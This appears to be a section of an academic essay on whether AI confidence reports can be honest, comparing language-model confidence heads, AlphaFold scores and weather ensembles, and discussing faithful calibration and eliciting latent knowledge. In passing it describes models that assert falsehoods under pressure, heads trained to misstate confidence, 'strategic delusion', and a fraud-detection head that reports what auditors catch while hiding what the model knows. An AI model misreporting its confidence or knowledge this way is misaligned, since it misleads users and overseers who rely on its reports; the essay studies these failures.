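*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a "calibration trap". Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% in each, and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so the user can't tell these answers from ones the model is nearly sure of. If the user takes a flat statement to mean at least 95% confidence, the wording overstates the model's confidence by at least 25 points. DeVilling compares the model to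 a doctor who is 60% confident in a diagnosis but tells the patient that they definitely have the disease.

A language model can state an unlikely answer in the same words as a likely one. Suppose it is asked for a date and assigns 70% probability to the right year and 2% to each of fifteen wrong ones. It has to write one year, and the rest of the sentence is the same whichever year it writes. The probabilities determine how often the model writes each year, but the wording doesn't show them.

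A P(IK) head produces its estimate before the model writes its answer, and the estimate goes to the program that requested it. Unless that program displays the number or feeds it back to the model, the number affects neither the answer nor the reader. So even when the head's 70% estimates are well calibrated, about three in ten of the answers given that estimate are wrong, and the model can still state them to the user without qualification.

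DeVilling blames preference training, arguing that human raters favour fluent, assured answers over hedged ones. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Its conclusion that calibration is the wrong thing to measure also goes too far. DeVilling contrasts a forecaster whose 60% rain forecasts come true 60% of the time with one who says "It might rain" when confidence is low, and says only the second respects the public's need for transparency. But the first forecaster also tells the public how uncertain she is, and more precisely. The trap arises because the confidence number is hidden, and showing it beside the answer would remove much of the problem.

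People also make flat statements without being certain, such as "the shop closes at six." Readers could learn to discount a model's flat statements if these were always about 70% reliable, but not if the model uses the same wording at 40%, 70% and 99% confidence.

Research on "faithful calibration" measures how well the confidence a model expresses in words matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is true. Earlier studies interpreted hedging phrases as people do and found that models used them poorly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) sets an easier test. If a model used "perhaps" in an unusual way but always for the same level of confidence, the word would still carry information.

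To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan sampled further answers to the same question and had a language model judge whether each one contradicted the sentence. If 5 of 20 further answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.75. The value of a marker such as "perhaps", for a given model and dataset, is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. Unhedged sentences get a value in the same way. Liu and Cohan did this for 13 models on 11 datasets, then checked how well each marker's value predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. These are the results for the five models whose rankings are also reported in the main text with unhedged sentences excluded.

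| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset | Rank correlation between datasets | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

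Someone who learned what "perhaps" means for Gemini-2.5-Flash on one dataset would typically be off by about 22 points on another. For four of these five models, the order of the hedges from least to most confident also changes a good deal from one dataset to the next. The order of all the markers looks more stable, but in those four models much of that stability comes from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences.

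Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro had some of the smallest errors across datasets, at 0.13 and 0.12. These small errors don't necessarily mean that their markers are informative, because the markers' values within a dataset had a standard deviation of only about 8% of the average, the lowest of the 13 models. If "certainly" and "perhaps" both go with about 90% agreement, their values on a new dataset are easy to predict, but the choice of word gives the reader almost no information, like a forecaster who always says 70%.

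Faithful calibration is much closer to Murphy's consistency than ordinary calibration is, because it compares the report with the speaker's own confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Researchers can also get around the obstacle that stopped Brooks and Doswell by sampling a model's answers many times. But agreement between samples is only a proxy for judgement, and reinforcement learning that sharpens a model's probabilities will raise agreement whether or not the model has learned anything. A model that passed the test by using "perhaps" to mean 95% confidence would also still mislead readers who didn't know it used the word that way.

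### Four questions about the three systems

The table applies four tests of an honest self-report to AlphaFold, weather ensembles and language-model confidence heads.

| Question | AlphaFold's scores | Ensemble spread | Language-model confidence heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an internal estimate from which the report could depart? | Only the head's own distribution | Only the forecasts themselves | Several candidates, which can disagree |
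| Is the report about the system itself or the difficulty of the case? | Mostly the protein | The weather and the model together | Mostly the question |
| Would it survive a reward for misreporting? | No | No | No, if the reward reaches the head |
| Does it cover the question the user asks? | If the question is how well the structure would match an experiment | If the question is about a quantity whose spread has been checked | If the question is how often the model would answer correctly |

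A report can be inconsistent only if there is something else it could contradict. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is the average of a distribution over 50 score bins, so only a bug or a deliberate change to the software could make it inconsistent with that distribution. An ensemble's spread is a property of the forecasts, so it can't be inconsistent with them.

The padded ranges from conformal prediction differ from the ensemble's own ranges and are more reliable as a result. Nobody would call the padding dishonest, because the ensemble isn't a speaker with a view to misrepresent. The speaker, if there is one, is the weather service that publishes the range. For a machine, then, it has no value in itself that the report matches the internal estimate when a correction would serve users better.

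A language model's token probabilities, the agreement between its samples, P(True), P(IK) and any percentage it writes can indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which of these is the model's belief, so a mismatch between two of them doesn't show which one misreports the other.

Whether the estimates are about the system itself affects whether they are *self*-reports but not whether they are honest, since a student can be honest about how hard an exam was. pLDDT is much better at separating easy proteins from hard ones than at ranking several predictions of the same protein, which suggests that it mostly reflects the protein. FGN's spread combines the unpredictability of the weather with disagreement among its four networks, and only the disagreement is about the model. In cross-model tests, P(IK) carried a small amount of information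 about the particular model in addition to the question's general difficulty.

A good test of a person's honesty is whether they tell the truth when lying would benefit them. Outcome-trained estimates fail this test if the network is trained with a reward for misstating confidence. A network trained on the ordinary CRPS with two ensemble members learns to give too little spread, and one rewarded for stating higher confidence learns to state 100%. Scores can mislead even without retraining, as when a search for high pLDDT produced protein sequences that failed in the laboratory.

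Evans and colleagues describe a related failure called "strategic delusion". If developers reward a system for stating a convenient falsehood but also check that its statements match its beliefs, training can satisfy both demands by making the system believe the falsehood. A confidence estimate with no separate judgement behind it can fail only in this way, because changing the report also changes the judgement. Comparing the report with the internal estimate would find nothing wrong, but comparing it with outcomes would expose the error. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty. It is also a good reason to test calibration, even though calibration doesn't measure honesty. Language models need both kinds of check, since MASK found models that still gave the right answer when asked neutrally but asserted something else under pressure.

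An estimate can also be calibrated for one question while a user reads it as the answer to another. P(IK) estimates how often sampled answers to a question would match an answer key, but someone reading a particular answer wants to know whether that answer is true. Similarly, a drug designer may take a high pLDDT as a sign that a molecule will bind, or an electricity company may apply a forecast spread checked only at single wind farms to their total output. If a car dealer answers a question about reliability by saying that the car passed its inspection, the customer can fairly accuse him of evasion. A score doesn't choose which question to answer, so whoever displays it without saying what it estimates is responsible for the misreading.

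### The thermometer objection

Defenders of the narrow sense can argue that the lack of a separate judgement is an advantage, because it makes a system unable to deceive and therefore honest. People value honesty largely because it lets them rely on what they hear. A confidence head can't hold one estimate and report another, so users have one less reason to distrust it than they would any human adviser.

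A thermometer cannot deceive in the same sense, and people call it accurate or faulty, not honest. A digital thermometer's low-battery light is no more honest than its temperature display, even though the light, like a confidence estimate, signals when the system's own output may be unreliable.

Evans and colleagues limit their definition of honesty to systems with general competence in language. Without that limit, the definition would give odd results for AlphaFold, assuming AlphaFold has no beliefs. If its scores count as statements, none of them is honest, because AlphaFold doesn't believe them. If they don't count, AlphaFold is honest only in the trivial sense that it never states anything.

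An honest person, unlike a thermometer, could lie but tends not to. That tendency gives others some reason to trust the person on new subjects and under new temptations. People aren't consistently honest either, but someone who has repeatedly admitted serious mistakes at work is probably a better source than average on other things. A thermometer's accuracy gives no reason to trust the barometer next to it. Calibration is similar, because it holds for the kinds of input on which someone has checked it and may fail on others. Calling a calibrated head "honest" therefore encourages people to expect more from it than the evidence supports.

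A confidence head that can't deceive still doesn't protect users from the people who deploy it. A company could fit the head on easy questions, publish its excellent calibration, and sell the system for hard ones. Customers would still be deceived, even though every number from the head was an undistorted output of the network.

### Reports that nobody can check

A confidence head can learn from outcomes only when someone can determine the outcome. Suppose a bank's language model recommends rejecting a loan application and gives low income as the reason. If the bank grants some of these loans anyway, repayment records will show how often such recommendations are right, and developers could use those records to train a calibrated head. But the records don't show whether low income was the model's real reason, so the head could be accurate about the recommendations even if every explanation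 were false.

Developers can check some explanations by experiment. For example, they could raise only the applicant's income and see whether the recommendation changes. A head could even learn to predict the results of such experiments, and its estimates would then be trained on outcomes in the ordinary way. Kadavath and colleagues count such predictions as self-knowledge, which they take to cover a model's behaviour and reasoning as well as the facts it knows.

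But an experiment that varies only income doesn't show whether the model has a further aim that it leaves out of its explanations. If the developers ask people to rate the explanations instead, the head will learn which explanations people find convincing. Claims about the distant future or about what is morally right raise the same difficulty, because developers have no agreed outcome to label them with in time for training.

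"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows, including where people can't check the report. Kadavath and colleagues credit the term to Christiano and colleagues (2021) and distinguish the problem from factual accuracy. The problem is difficult because a system's reports can match every training label without reflecting what it knows.

Suppose a model examines the accounts of 1,000 companies, 50 of which are fraudulent, and its activations contain enough information to identify all 50. Human auditors catch only 40. The developers train a head to report fraud, using the auditors' verdicts as labels. A head that reported every fraud the model had detected would disagree with the labels in ten cases, so training favours a head that predicts the auditors' verdicts, which would match every label. That head would also score perfectly on a calibration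 test that used those verdicts.

If the ten hidden frauds were later discovered, the developers could correct the labels, and training would favour the head whose output matches what the model detected. Outcome-trained estimates are in this sense the easy case of eliciting latent knowledge, because developers eventually learn the truth. Success there provides some evidence that networks contain usable information about their own errors, but no direct evidence about reports that can never be checked. P(IK) lost its calibration even in the move from trivia to school maths problems, and researchers noticed only because they could mark the answers.
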